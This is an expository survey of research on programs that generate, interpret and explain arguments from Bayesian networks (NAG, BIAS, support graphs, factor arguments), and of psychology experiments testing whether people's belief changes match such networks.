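An argument's normative strength is its effect on the claim in the normative network, and its persuasiveness is its effect on the claim in the user network. The two can differ even when the networks contain the same information, because NAG can change how the user network updates. In *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation*, Korb, McConachy and Zukerman built into this updating three errors that psychologists have found in human reasoning.

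One bias that NAG models is neglect of base rates. In a well-known puzzle, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. Bayes' theorem gives 0.8 × 0.15 / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 41%. Most people answer 80%, which would be correct if half the cabs were Blue. NAG models this error by flattening the user's prior towards equal shares. The testimony's normative strength leaves Blue less likely than not, but its persuasiveness makes Blue look very likely to the user.

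NAG also models belief bias, the tendency to overrate evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. It multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor that depends on the user's prior. The factor is 1 at a prior of 50%. For evidence in favour of a claim, it is below 1 if the user doubts the claim and above 1 if the user accepts it. For example, with a prior of 20% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, ordinary updating gives 50%. With a factor of one half (an invented value), the ratio falls to 2 and the posterior to 33%, so NAG would have to find more evidence to move this user as far. The third error is overconfidence, which makes likely events seem closer to certain and unlikely ones closer to impossible.

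NAG can predict a reader's mistakes and could use them to persuade, so it has a setting, the system attitude, that limits how far it may do so. In one example it has to convince Professor H that Dr A, a job applicant he knows and likes, will publish often. Three pieces of evidence bring the probability of this to 70% in the normative network. In the professor's network, which starts at 80% and includes belief bias, the same evidence brings it to 90%. If the setting allows it, NAG stops there. Otherwise it has to build a larger argument.

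NAG can also argue more thoroughly when it models the errors in a person's reasoning. In one example, Professor J is about to reject Dr C because of his weak university. When NAG models Professor J's overconfidence, it cites Dr C's ability, publications, book contract and references to bring Professor J's belief in its conclusion to 70%. When it does not, it cites only the publications and references.

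NAG uses a premise only if it is accepted in both the user network and the normative network, so the design keeps it from arguing from a falsehood just because the reader believes it. The safeguards on inferences are weaker. Someone who chose a low normative range and a high user range, and allowed the program to exploit errors, could get an argument that convinces people of more than the evidence supports. The normative range also protects readers only as far as the normative network is accurate, and the developers built that network by hand.

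Korb and colleagues describe their treatment of human error as simple and probably naive, and note that such errors depend heavily on the setting. For example, people do use the 85% figure in the cab story when it is the share of accidents that Green cabs cause, rather than their share of the fleet as in the original. A fixed curve applied to every prior would miss this difference.

The wording of an argument also matters, and the user network doesn't represent it. In *Using Argumentation Strategies in Automated Argument Generation*, Zukerman, McConachy and Korb had NAG build different forms of argument from the same network. It could reason from premises to the claim, suppose that no asteroid had struck and derive a contradiction with the iridium, or present the asteroid as the best explanation of the iridium. A group of 35 readers liked the plain argument from premises best and the contradiction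 least, with a difference significant at the 1% level. Another 40 readers split evenly over three arguments that evil in the world rules out God. Several readers said they preferred the plain asteroid argument because it contained more information, so the preference may have had little to do with its form. The study also asked only which argument readers liked, and that may not be the one that changes their minds.

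### What the first trials measured

The 1998 paper reports a small web test. Respondents gave their opinions on four propositions, read an asteroid argument, and then answered the questions again. The developers chose the argument to fit each respondent's initial opinions, leaving out the support for a cooling if the respondent already accepted one. People wrote the English text by hand from the program's output. The figures below cover only respondents who started with no opinion or a wrong one.

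| Proposition | Moved to the correct belief | Average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A large asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago | 58% | 0.50 |
| The climate suddenly cooled at that time | 36% | 0.32 |
| Iridium is abundant in the Earth's crust (false) | 83% | 0.84 |
| Iridium is abundant in asteroids | 92.5% | 1.81 |

There were 32 respondents, and only the largest of the four shifts was statistically significant. That shift concerned a fact the developers had taken from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which readers could accept on authority without following an argument. The shift for the asteroid proposition, which did need the network, could be due to chance. Also, people who begin with no opinion or a wrong one can only move towards the right answer or stay where they are, so some movement would be likely after any text on the subject. Zukerman and colleagues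 had no comparison group that read a different text, so they could not measure this effect.

Updating a whole network can take too long for a conversation, so NAG simulates attention, using spreading activation to keep the calculation small. The developers ran the program with and without this feature on five test problems, 17 times in all. It cut the average time from 131.4 to 32.8 seconds on a financial problem with 120 propositions and from 25 to 12.5 seconds on the asteroid problem. The argument came out the same in every run but one. These figures are for moderate settings. When activation faded very slowly and the threshold was very low, so many marginal propositions came in that the program could be slower than with no attention. Very fast fading and a very high threshold could also slow it down.

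Updating only the part of the network in focus makes the program faster but less accurate. The developers also discovered late that their updating method differed from Pearl's in networks with loops, where two variables are connected by more than one route. The doping network has a loop because two samples share two parents. The developers saw no effect on their examples and planned to install the standard method, but until then the normative network did not always give the posterior that probability theory requires.

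McConachy and colleagues report that NAG handled about a dozen problems from different fields successfully, judging by human intuition, though they call their evaluation "informal and incomplete". People had to build the networks for every problem, but after that the program generally needed no help. The project showed that a fixed procedure can select, check and shorten an argument on subjects as different as asteroids and job applicants. It did not show whether the resulting arguments are better than those a person would write from the same facts. The developers promised to make that comparison, but their follow-up trials measured other things.

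### Letting the reader argue back

The next version let users change an argument after reading it. They could ask for the support behind a proposition, force a proposition into or out of the argument, ask NAG to consider a particular fact, or ask what would happen if a belief were different. If NAG could not argue for the claim, it now tried arguing for the opposite, as users of an earlier version had suggested.

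In NAG's test story, Scratchy, a spy, has been shot in his upstairs bedroom. Itchy's fingerprints are on the gun, but the marks under the window are round, like the feet of Poochie's ladder, and Itchy's ladder has oblong feet. NAG argued that Itchy very probably had no opportunity and was very probably innocent. When one user removed the proposition that Itchy fired the gun, the conclusion strengthened to almost certain innocence. The same user then asked what would follow from an even chance that Itchy had been outside the window, and the conclusion weakened to "possible innocence". Such changes show a reader which assumptions the conclusion depends on, which a finished text rarely makes clear.

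Zukerman and colleagues tried this version on 16 current and former members of their own department. The average belief in Itchy's guilt was 41% after the first argument and 36% after the interactive stage, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven people lowered their belief. Confidence fell after the first argument and mostly recovered during the interaction. The trial had no comparison group that spent the same time rereading the argument, so it can't separate the effect of the interactive features from that of further thought. Several users said the program had ignored relevant factors, so agreeing with it would not necessarily have improved their judgment.

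In that version users chose from menus. BIAS, the Bayesian Interactive Argumentation System, could also answer objections. *Towards the Generation of Rebuttals in a Bayesian Argumentation System*, by Jitnah, Zukerman and colleagues, illustrates it with another murder case, in which BIAS argues that Mr Green probably did not kill Mr Body, mainly because he was probably not in the garden at the time of death. The user can object with a single proposition. BIAS looks in the user network for the route from that proposition to the claim, to infer the user's reasoning, and then calculates its effect in the normative network.

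If the user says that only Mr Green had access to the gun, BIAS replies that this is very improbable and would hardly matter if it were true. Mr Green would then almost certainly have fired the gun, making it even more likely that he had the means to kill, but BIAS had already rated that as very probable in its argument. If the user says instead that the two men were not enemies, which contradicts the argument directly, BIAS builds a separate argument that they were. The hardest case is an objection that is both true and damaging, such as evidence that Mr Green was in the garden at 11. BIAS then searches for other grounds for his innocence. In this example it finds too few and ends with a moderate belief in his guilt. The developers intended this because they wanted the program to report the truth as far as it could rather than try to win.

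BIAS first said that the men were "possibly" enemies. When challenged, it added that a neighbour had heard them arguing and concluded that they "probably" were, which slightly raised the chance of Mr Green's guilt. Jitnah and colleagues acknowledge that shortening an argument by leaving out evidence changes its stated probability, and that a program may look inconsistent or even deceitful if the probability it states differs from the one it holds. They had not yet tested the rebuttals on people.

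### The detective game

A later version of BIAS reversed the roles, so that the user argued and the program tried to understand. In the game that Zukerman and George (2005), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Argument Interpretation*, describe, the user is a junior detective who explores a virtual crime scene and reports to a boss who never leaves his desk. The user builds an argument by picking propositions from menus and attaching one of seven degrees of belief, from very likely to very unlikely. People skip steps, so the program has to find the part of its 32-variable network that the user most probably had in mind. It applies Bayes' theorem to the candidates:

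P(interpretation | argument) ∝ P(interpretation) × P(argument | interpretation)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor favours simple interpretations, and the second favours those that match the user's links and stated beliefs.

A user might argue that Mr Green had the opportunity because a neighbour saw him around the garden at 11. One interpretation has four variables and connects the two claims through his being in the garden at the time of death. The other has six and connects them through a visit to Mr Body and a quarrel that night. There are 35,960 ways to choose four variables from 32 and 906,192 ways to choose six, which favours the shorter interpretation by about 25 to 1. Interpretations in the developers' experiments averaged 11 variables, which makes a length of six about four times as probable as a length of four. Together these make the shorter interpretation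 6.25 times as probable before the user's words are considered, and the fit with those words adds a factor of about 1.2.

The ranking can reverse when the program takes into account what the user has recently seen. If the user has overheard gossip about the visit and the quarrel, the longer interpretation becomes almost five times as probable as the shorter. If the program also assumes that facts remind people of similar facts, the shorter one is again more probable, by 14 to 1. So the interpretation the program chooses can depend more on its model of human memory than on the argument.

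Zukerman and George first tested the method on 4,280 arguments that they took from the program's own network and distorted by changing beliefs and adding and removing propositions and links. The program found some interpretation in 91% of trials and recovered the original exactly in 56%. Performance fell as arguments grew longer. With nine links, the program failed to find any interpretation more often than it found the right one. Since every original came from the network, the test could not cover cases where a person reasons in a way the network does not allow for.

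They also asked volunteers to rate interpretations of other people's arguments from 1 to 5. The 24 people who rated the only interpretation of a fairly complex argument gave it an average of 4.0. In the other three sets the averages ranged from 2.8 to 3.7, and none of the preferences between rival interpretations was significant at the usual 5% level. The volunteers judged whether an interpretation was reasonable, but nobody asked the person who made the argument whether it matched what they meant.

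Most of the complaints were about unexplained jumps in belief. In one interpretation, Mr Green likely had the means to murder Mr Body, and this implied that he was a little unlikely to have murdered him. The conclusion was reasonable because Mr Green probably lacked the opportunity, but the interpretation left that out. Some volunteers also rejected the network's assumption that enemies very likely have a motive to kill, and tended to dismiss any interpretation that used it.

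George, Zukerman and Niemann (2007), in *Inferences, suppositions and explanatory extensions in argument interpretation*, tried to repair the jumps by having BIAS add unstated facts that explain a surprising conclusion and guess what the user must be assuming, for instance that the time of death was 11. To test the guesses, they gave 34 people four short arguments and asked what the speaker was supposing. In one case 30 of them put the program's guess first, and in another 19 did. In a third, 10 chose the program's guess and 11 chose a rival. In the fourth, confusing instructions divided people between "the time of death was 11" and its opposite. Respondents picked mainly from a short list that already contained the program's guess, which makes agreement easier than it would be in conversation.

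While designing the repairs, George and colleagues surveyed people about which inferences they found acceptable. People preferred an inference with three premises that pointed in different directions to one with two premises that pointed in the same direction. This preference is awkward for NAG's last step, which deletes every premise the target ranges do not require.

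## Extracting and explaining the arguments inside a network

NAG and BIAS looked for propositions that would persuade a particular reader, while later researchers started from a finished network. Somebody enters the evidence, the software returns a posterior of 94%, and a judge or doctor wants to know which evidence produced that number, how it did so, and how much each piece contributed. The calculation does not show this because the software combines all the evidence at once.

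### Support graphs

Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, first build a support graph, which shows every route by which other variables could bear on the target. They add the evidence afterwards, so the same graph can be used with any set of observations.

Their example is a criminal case with five yes-or-no variables. One suspect in twenty has a motive, and a motive raises the probability that he committed the crime from 1% to 50%. A psychologist reports a motive in 60% of cases where there is one and 10% where there isn't. The probability that the suspect has an identical twin is 1%. His DNA is certain to match if he committed the crime or has a twin, and otherwise the chance of a match is one in a million.

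The method starts from the crime and adds its parents (the motive), its children (the DNA match) and its children's other parents (the twin). It then does the same for each of these, which adds the psychologist's report as support for the motive. Each branch carries a list of variables it may not use, which prevents circular arguments. The list also keeps the method from treating a twin as evidence of guilt on the grounds that a twin makes a match more likely and a match makes guilt more likely. Once there is a match, a twin is evidence of innocence, so the method forbids the step from the match to the twin and links the twin directly to the crime.

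Timmer and colleagues prove that two diagrams implying the same independences always give the same support graph, so the direction of the reversible arrows doesn't affect it. Each variable appears once in the support graph if the network has no loops, but with loops a variable can appear many times, and the graph can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Suppose the psychologist reports a motive and the DNA matches. The method removes the twin, about whom there is no evidence, and turns the rest into a two-step argument in which the report supports a motive, and the motive and the match together support guilt. For each conclusion, the method compares yes with no and keeps whichever has more support, measured by either the likelihood ratio or the posterior odds. The report multiplies the odds of a motive by 6. The report and the match together multiply the odds of guilt by about 409, raising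 the probability of guilt from 3.5% to 93.6%.

Each argument includes all the evidence for and against its conclusion, so Timmer and colleagues read the conclusion as holding "because or despite" the premises. This wording hides a conflict in the evidence in their longer example, a civil case about a car crash. The passenger claimed that the driver had been speeding in a bend, and the driver replied that the passenger, who was drunk, had pulled the handbrake. The extracted argument concludes that the driver was not speeding, with a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Their tables show that this figure combines two opposing pieces of evidence. Tyre marks that suggest slowing are 3.5 times as probable if the driver was not speeding. The skid is weak evidence of speeding, by a factor of about 1.25, because in this network speeding always leads to a skid, while a pulled handbrake locks the wheels only 80%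 of the time. Dividing 3.5 by 1.25 gives 2.8.

The choice of measure also changes the intermediate steps. An argument based on likelihood ratios includes "the driver lost control", because the evidence makes this slightly more likely. An argument based on posterior odds includes "the driver did not lose control", because the odds against a loss of control are still about 80,000 to 1. Both are correct, but a juror who saw them side by side would probably think one was a mistake.

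### Arguments that attack one another

Timmer and colleagues express their results in terms of formal argumentation, which mostly builds on a 1995 framework by Phan Minh Dung. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes the framework as a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.

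Three arguments concern Sam, the swimmer with two positive samples. Argument *a* is that she doped, because both samples were positive. Argument *b* attacks *a* on the grounds that she was taking M879, which can cause positive results. Argument *c* attacks *b* on the grounds that her doctor's statement is a forgery. The set containing *a* and *c* is admissible, but the set containing only *a* is not, because nothing in that set attacks *b*. If somebody shows that the statement is genuine, *c* is removed, so *b* is accepted and *a* is rejected.

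Vreeswijk, in *Argumentation in Bayesian Belief Networks*, tried to run a contest between arguments directly on a network. He turned each row of each probability table into rules, such as "if net worth is low and the profession pays a medium income, future income is promising (0.4)". Chains of rules form an argument, and its strength is the probability that everything in it except the conclusion is true. An argument attacks another if it contradicts part of it and is stronger than that part.

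In his demonstration, the program assesses a loan applicant aged 28 with average assets and a medium-income profession. Its best argument for good credit has a strength of only 0.00077, because the argument assumes a complete description of the applicant, including an excellent payment history that nobody has observed. The description is inconsistent, since one branch of the argument assumes an income between 30,001 and 70,000 and another assumes at most 30,000. The program also looks for reasons only among a variable's parents, so it never uses evidence about an effect to support a conclusion about its cause. In the doping network, it could not use a positive sample to support the claim that Sam dopes.

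Support graphs avoid both problems, but attacks play only a small role in them. Each argument has a rival with the same premises and the opposite conclusion, and the one the network supports more strongly defeats the other.

In *On Extracting Arguments from Bayesian Network Representations of Evidential Reasoning*, Keppens aims to produce the diagrams that lawyers draw, in which arrows run from evidence to conclusion. He reverses the network's arrows and then works out which other variables the argument needs. In his example, a suspect may have broken a window. Glass lands on the clothes of 90% of culprits and 1% of innocent people. A search finds it 90% of the time if it happens soon and 30% of the time if it happens late. Finding glass is 90 times as probable if the suspect is guilty, whether the search was early or late, so an argument from found glass can leave out the delay. The delay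 matters when the search finds no glass, because that result favours innocence by about 5 to 1 if the search was early but only 1.4 to 1 if it was late. Keppens calls a variable like the delay an inhibitor and gives a test that detects inhibitors from the probability tables.

### Factor arguments

Timmer's method gives one strength for all the premises of a step together. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, set out to score each line of reasoning separately. His factor argument is a route from one or more observed variables to the target, crossing a probability table at each step. ("Factor" is a technical name for a table of this kind.)

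At each variable on the route, the method keeps a weight for every state, and only the ratios between weights matter. An observed state has weight 1 and its alternatives have weight 0. To move to the next variable, the method multiplies the entries in the probability table linking the two variables by the incoming weights, then adds up the products for each state of the next variable. It divides each sum by the sum it would get with no evidence, so that the result reflects only the evidence's contribution.

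Take the doping network without M879, and ask how far a positive sample A should raise our expectation that sample B is positive. Crossing the first table gives weights of 0.95 for doping and 0.02 for not doping. Crossing the second gives:

| Sample B | With the evidence | Without it | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9029 | 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97 | 0.931 |
| Negative | 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0671 | 0.05 + 0.98 = 1.03 | 0.065 |

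The quotients favour a positive sample B by 14.3 to 1. The argument's strength is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 2.66. An argument with positive strength supports the outcome, one with negative strength opposes it, and one with zero strength has no effect. If the target has more than two states, the method compares the weight of one state with the average weight of the others. Multiplying a swimmer's prior odds by 14.3 gives a 30% chance that sample B is positive, while the correct figure is 32%. The method is a heuristic and is not always this accurate.

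Two factor arguments are independent if multiplying their effects gives the same result as running them together as a single argument. Without M879 in the network, the arguments from the two samples to doping are independent. Each sample favours doping by 47.5 to 1, and together they favour it by 47.5 × 47.5, or about 2,256 to 1.

Now put M879 back, with the values derived earlier for its effect on the test, and keep only sample A. The target is doping.

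| Evidence | Weight for doping | Weight for not doping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A is positive | 0.95 + 0.98 = 1.93 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | 16.1 |
| Sam takes M879 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.8 |

The product of the separate effects is 16.1 and the joint effect is 9.8, so the arguments are not independent. Exact independence is rare, however, and a method that insisted on it would merge nearly everything. Sevilla therefore accepts two arguments as approximately independent if the logarithms differ by less than a threshold, which is 0.5 in most of his examples. Here the difference is ln(16.1 / 9.8) ≈ 0.495. The program would just about list two separate reasons, a strong one from the sample and an empty one from the medication. (A slightly different reconstruction of the table would put the difference just over 0.5.)

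To find the arguments, the program lists every route from an observed variable to the target that does not pass through another observed variable. It tries combinations of routes and keeps those it cannot split into approximately independent parts. It then discards any argument contained in a larger one and sorts the rest by strength. The number of routes and combinations grows so fast that larger networks need limits on both. When these limits are applied, the program finishes by merging any pairs of arguments that are still dependent.

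### Putting the arguments into sentences

Sevilla demonstrates the wording on ASIA, a small teaching network about lung disease. In the example, the X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not have tuberculosis. The program outputs that the abnormal X-ray is evidence of a lung disease, and that a lung disease without tuberculosis is evidence of lung cancer, and it labels both inferences strong. It uses "causes" for steps along an arrow and "is evidence that" for steps against one. A contrastive version first gives the conclusion usually drawn from a lung disease and then explains what the absence of tuberculosis adds.

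The later version, *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), uses the word "strongly" for every strength from 1 to 10, which in odds is about 3 to 1 up to 22,000 to 1. A single positive sample is described as strong evidence of doping both before and after the doctor confirms the M879. A reader of the plain version would not learn that the doctor's statement had changed anything.

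Sevilla checked the scores against message passing, a standard updating algorithm that is exact in networks without loops. For 200 random questions on each of two networks, he multiplied the target's prior odds by the effects of all the arguments the program found. On ASIA the average error was 7.8 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for ignoring the evidence. On ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, it was 8.6, compared with 22.4. But measured in log odds, the scale the program uses to score arguments, the error on ALARM was barely lower than for ignoring the evidence (2.01 against 2.06).

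Sevilla and colleagues repeated the test on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points. The method ranked probabilities much as message passing did, with rank correlations of at least 0.92, but it exaggerated the strength of arguments. They recommend it for networks of about 20 variables, because larger ones take too long.

### A trial with readers

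Sevilla and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, recruiting 25 computer scientists and engineers from their professional network. Seven of the 25 had never heard of Bayesian networks, and two were experienced users. They excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each person saw two of three scenarios on ASIA, each with three explanations. The baseline stated how the target's probability had changed and showed pictures of the network before and after. The incremental method, which other researchers had designed for clinicians, sorted the important evidence into items that supported the change and items that did not. The third explanation used factor arguments. The last two also came with pictures.

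| | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand how and why (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The factor arguments were significantly better for understanding than the other two, but not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. When asked about combinations, people most often chose the factor arguments together with the baseline. Some found the step-by-step text too detailed, and some could not see why the incremental method had disregarded certain evidence.

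This is good evidence that technically trained readers preferred the factor arguments on a small network, but much weaker evidence that they understood the network better, because nobody tested whether they could predict how it would respond to new evidence. The 41 votes came from about 21 people voting twice, but the significance test treats them as independent. The readers were also not doctors, although the network was medical.

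Most participants said that the pictures helped a great deal. A possible reason, according to a commenter on the forum post *A framework to explain Bayesian models*, is that people have decent intuitions about causal diagrams and English is poor at expressing them. For example, it is hard to distinguish in words between an immediate cause and one further upstream, but a quick sketch makes the difference obvious.

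### Faults that the Spider problem exposed

In 2024 Cao, Fuchs and Keshmirian ran Sevilla's 2021 program on a puzzle about a spy called the Spider, who may be hiding in a facility. Two reliable agents, Emerson and Quinn, report that he is not there. A third, Sawyer, reports that he is. Phone records, which may be forged, suggest that Emerson and Quinn work for the Spider, in which case they report the opposite of the truth.

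The program counted Quinn's report that the Spider was absent as evidence that he was present. Cao and colleagues traced this to the program giving every state of an unobserved variable equal weight, whatever its prior. The same fault affects the doping example above. The program adds up the rows for athletes who do and do not take M879 as if half of all athletes took it, which reduces the effect of a positive sample from 47.5 to 16.1. With Cao and colleagues' correction, which restores the priors, the sample alone favours doping by 47.5 to 1 and the sample with M879 by 9.8 to 1. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 1.58, far above the threshold, so the program would present the sample and the medication together.

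They found three other faults:

- The program printed "certain inference" when an argument favoured no state over another. They changed the label to "equal effect inference".
- It gave an effect to arguments between variables that d-separation shows to be independent. They added a check at each step.
- It scored steps from effect to cause without the prior of the cause. They multiplied the prior in.

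The last repair includes the prior, which turns a measure of evidence into something like a posterior, so multiplying two such results counts the prior twice. For Sam's two samples, this would give odds of doping of 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23 instead of about 23.

On the Spider problem, the repaired program gave more plausible arguments and merged those that interacted at the standard threshold. Cao and colleagues tested it only on this network, and they did not measure its numerical error or show its explanations to readers.

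### Evidence that cannot be divided

The main difficulty, which better arithmetic does not remove, is that a piece of evidence may have no single strength. If officials learn of the positive samples first, the statement from Sam's doctor cuts the odds of doping by a factor of about 23, lowering the probability from 95.79% to 49.24%. If they learn of the M879 first, the statement does not change the odds, because taking the medication is not in itself evidence about doping, and the samples then multiply the odds by 96 instead of about 2,250. The final probability is the same in either order, but the doctor's statement has a different strength in each. Both strengths are correct, and a list with one strength for each reason can include only one of them.

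Two pieces of evidence can also support a conclusion more strongly together than their separate effects combined. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and a statement that is true only if both land heads. Learning that one coin landed heads triples the odds of the statement, from 1:3 to 1:1. Tripling the odds twice would raise the probability to 75%, but two heads make the statement certain.

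A program can handle such cases by presenting the interacting evidence as one argument. This is accurate, but it gives the reader a single number for several pieces of evidence, as the support graphs did. The threshold sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation, and Cao and colleagues say the best setting varies by case.

Keshmirian and Fuchs compared the methods of Timmer, Keppens and Sevilla on the Spider problem and concluded that none of them made explaining away visible. Timmer's support graph has the same shape whether or not the evidence triggers the effect. Sevilla's list shows the strengths of the arguments but not how they interact. Keppens's diagram does best because it shows the Spider's presence and the agents' disloyalty as rival explanations of the same reports, but its verbal labels can stay the same when the probability changes a lot. Keshmirian and Fuchs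 also point out that interacting premises can have different roles. A positive sample is evidence of doping on its own, but the M879 is evidence about doping only in combination with the sample. Explaining away can even reverse when the common effect is itself uncertain, as when officials have only heard a rumour of a failed test.

They think text is more promising than static diagrams because it can follow the order in which evidence arrives. In Sam's case, it could describe how the samples made doping very likely and how the doctor's statement then removed most of their weight as evidence.

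### What each representation keeps

The doctor's statement weakens the step from the positive samples to doping without suggesting that Sam is clean. Argumentation theorists call this undercutting, as opposed to rebutting, which means arguing for a contrary conclusion. A network's diagram does not show this difference, so a reader has to find it in the sample's probability table. Timmer and colleagues used only rebuttal in their 2016 method.

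Argument diagrams can also record why someone accepts a rule and what supports it. Keppens notes that a network usually leaves this out. Vreeswijk adds that argumentation suits disputes, where each side produces evidence in response to the other's objections. With a network, the user enters the evidence and recalculates, and the posterior does not depend on who raised which point.

In return, the network gives a probability, where Dung's framework on its own only accepts an argument or does not. It puts the probability that Sam doped at 49%, which matters to a tribunal with a 98% threshold. Networks also deal correctly with reasons that combine in unexpected ways. Vreeswijk's example is two drugs that each work well against a disease but work less well together. A probability table has a row for a patient who takes both, so the network gives the right answer. A set of rules normally has one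 rule for each drug and none for the pair, and Vreeswijk argues that no general principle can supply the missing rule. This is also why he calls the translation from network to arguments the easy half. Translating arguments into a network requires a probability for every combination of premises, including the many that nobody mentioned in the argument.

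## Experiments on whether people judge arguments as networks predict

The trials of NAG and of Sevilla's program measured whether readers liked an argument or moved towards its conclusion. Psychologists have studied whether people's beliefs change by the amount that a Bayesian network would calculate.

Much of the theory comes from the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford. They hold that an argument is strong to the degree that it should change a person's belief in its conclusion. Its strength therefore depends on its content and the person's prior beliefs, as well as its logical form. Kevin Korb, one of NAG's developers, applied the same idea to the textbook fallacies and found more merit in them than most logicians allow.

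One such fallacy is the argument from ignorance, such as "nobody has shown that this drug is harmful, so it is safe". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug has a 50% chance of being harmful, and that a trial detects harm 30% of the time if the drug is harmful and never reports harm if it is safe. One clean trial raises the probability that the drug is safe to 59%, and ten independent clean trials raise it to 97%. Only the argument from ten trials should convince people, although both arguments have the same form.

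### A network for expert opinion

Textbooks have often treated the appeal to authority as a fallacy too. The philosopher Douglas Walton instead listed questions that a listener should ask about it. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) summarizes them as how credible the expert is, whether the claim lies in the expert's field, what the expert actually asserted, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence there is. The list doesn't settle how much a bad answer should weaken the argument.

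Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, built a Bayesian network around two of these questions. It has four variables: the claim, the source's expertise, the source's trustworthiness and the source's report. Arrows run into the report from the other three. Expertise is the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness is the intention to give it. A carpenter with surplus wood to sell may know a great deal about wood and still recommend the wrong kind. (*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) extends the approach to a reworked version of Walton's whole list.)

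In *Trump supported it?!*, Madsen (2016) collected numbers for this network from 252 American voters in the summer of 2015. They rated five presidential candidates for trustworthiness and political expertise on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how likely each kind of person would be to support a good policy and a bad one. Donald Trump's average ratings were 18.4 for trustworthiness and 19.6 for expertise. If we treat these ratings as independent probabilities, the network contains the following numbers.

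| Trustworthy | Expert | Probability for Trump | Supports a good policy | Supports a bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.6% | 80.4% | 22.6% |
| Yes | No | 14.8% | 58.2% | 42.3% |
| No | Yes | 16.0% | 34.6% | 59.9% |
| No | No | 65.7% | 18.0% | 71.3% |

Weighting the last two columns by the middle one gives a 28.9% chance that Trump supports a good policy and a 63.4% chance that he supports a bad one. The participants read a dialogue in which one speaker has no idea whether a policy is good, so Madsen set the prior at 50%. After Trump's support, the probability that the policy is good is

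P(good | support) = 0.289 / (0.289 + 0.634) ≈ 31%

The participants' average answer was 31.4%. If Trump attacks the policy, the same calculation gives 66%, and their average answer was 63.5%.

An endorsement can backfire because of the last row of the table, which shows that these voters thought someone neither honest nor expert would support bad policies far more often than good ones. In an older network by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source answers at random, so a distrusted person's support can fail to raise belief but can never lower it. Which network fits an untrustworthy person depends on whether that person is pursuing an agenda or merely guessing.

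### How closely people's answers followed

Harris and colleagues ran two experiments in which people rated how convincing a claim was after somebody appealed to an expert's opinion. The ratings were broadly consistent with the network's predictions, though Madsen notes that the fit was noisier when another speaker in the dialogue disagreed with the expert's advice. Madsen's own study used real people about whom participants already had opinions, instead of abstractly described, fictitious sources.

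Madsen's predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in the average answers (R²), but the regression appears to have used only ten averages, one for support and one for attack by each candidate. R² can also be high when predictions are consistently too high or too low, as long as they rise and fall with the answers. For individuals, the predictions accounted for 46% of the variation after support and 32% after an attack. Madsen kept participants who had answered 50 to every question about the probability table or had reversed the scale. Men and women also responded differently to Hillary Clinton's statements, although they had rated her trustworthiness and expertise similarly, so something outside the network influenced them.

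In a second study, 511 people heard about a statement by Jeb Bush and one by Bernie Sanders, in either order. Madsen used the posterior after the first statement as the prior for the second. The fit fell to 69% for averages and to between 16% and 19% for individuals. If the two statements are independent given the truth about the policy, their order should not matter. But order made a difference of 7 to 12 points in three of the four combinations, and the later speaker apparently carried more weight.

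The predictions were also much worse when the two politicians agreed. The gaps between predicted and observed averages totalled 32.5 points across the four conditions where the politicians agreed and 8.3 points across the four where they disagreed. Madsen suggests that participants expected opponents to disagree. If so, the predictions were off partly because the network has no variable for party.

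Other studies have applied similar networks to other settings:

- The psychologist David Lagnado reported two studies of witness testimony, with 101 and 102 participants, in which the network combined a witness's trustworthiness with their access to accurate information. It accounted for 87% and 70% of the variation in ratings of guilt.
- Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), showed 232 professionals invented emails in which one employee advises another. Advice from a reliable sender shifted ratings by about 21 points more than advice from an unreliable one, and a strong argument by about 19 points more than a weak one. Adding "Edited by ChatGPT" to the sign-off made emails about 7 points less persuasive, whoever sent them and however good the argument was. Participants were rating how likely the other employee was to follow the advice, so the study measured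 how persuasive they expected an email to be, rather than what they themselves believed.

A network like this also predicts that people will revise their opinion of a source after hearing its report. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested this in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, using Bovens and Hartmann's network, where a reliable source always reports the truth. If a claim has a prior of 30% and several independent sources each have a 50% chance of being reliable (an invented figure), the first report that the claim is true raises the claim's probability to 56%. It also lowers the chance that the first source is reliable to 37.5%, because a surprising report is more likely to come from a source that is guessing. When a second source agrees, the first source's chance of being reliable rises to 53%, and when a third agrees, it rises to 61%.

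Participants' ratings of reliability fell, then rose, then fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school. These changes follow the pattern the network predicts, which is a weaker test than matching its numerical predictions.

### Three ways people depart from the networks

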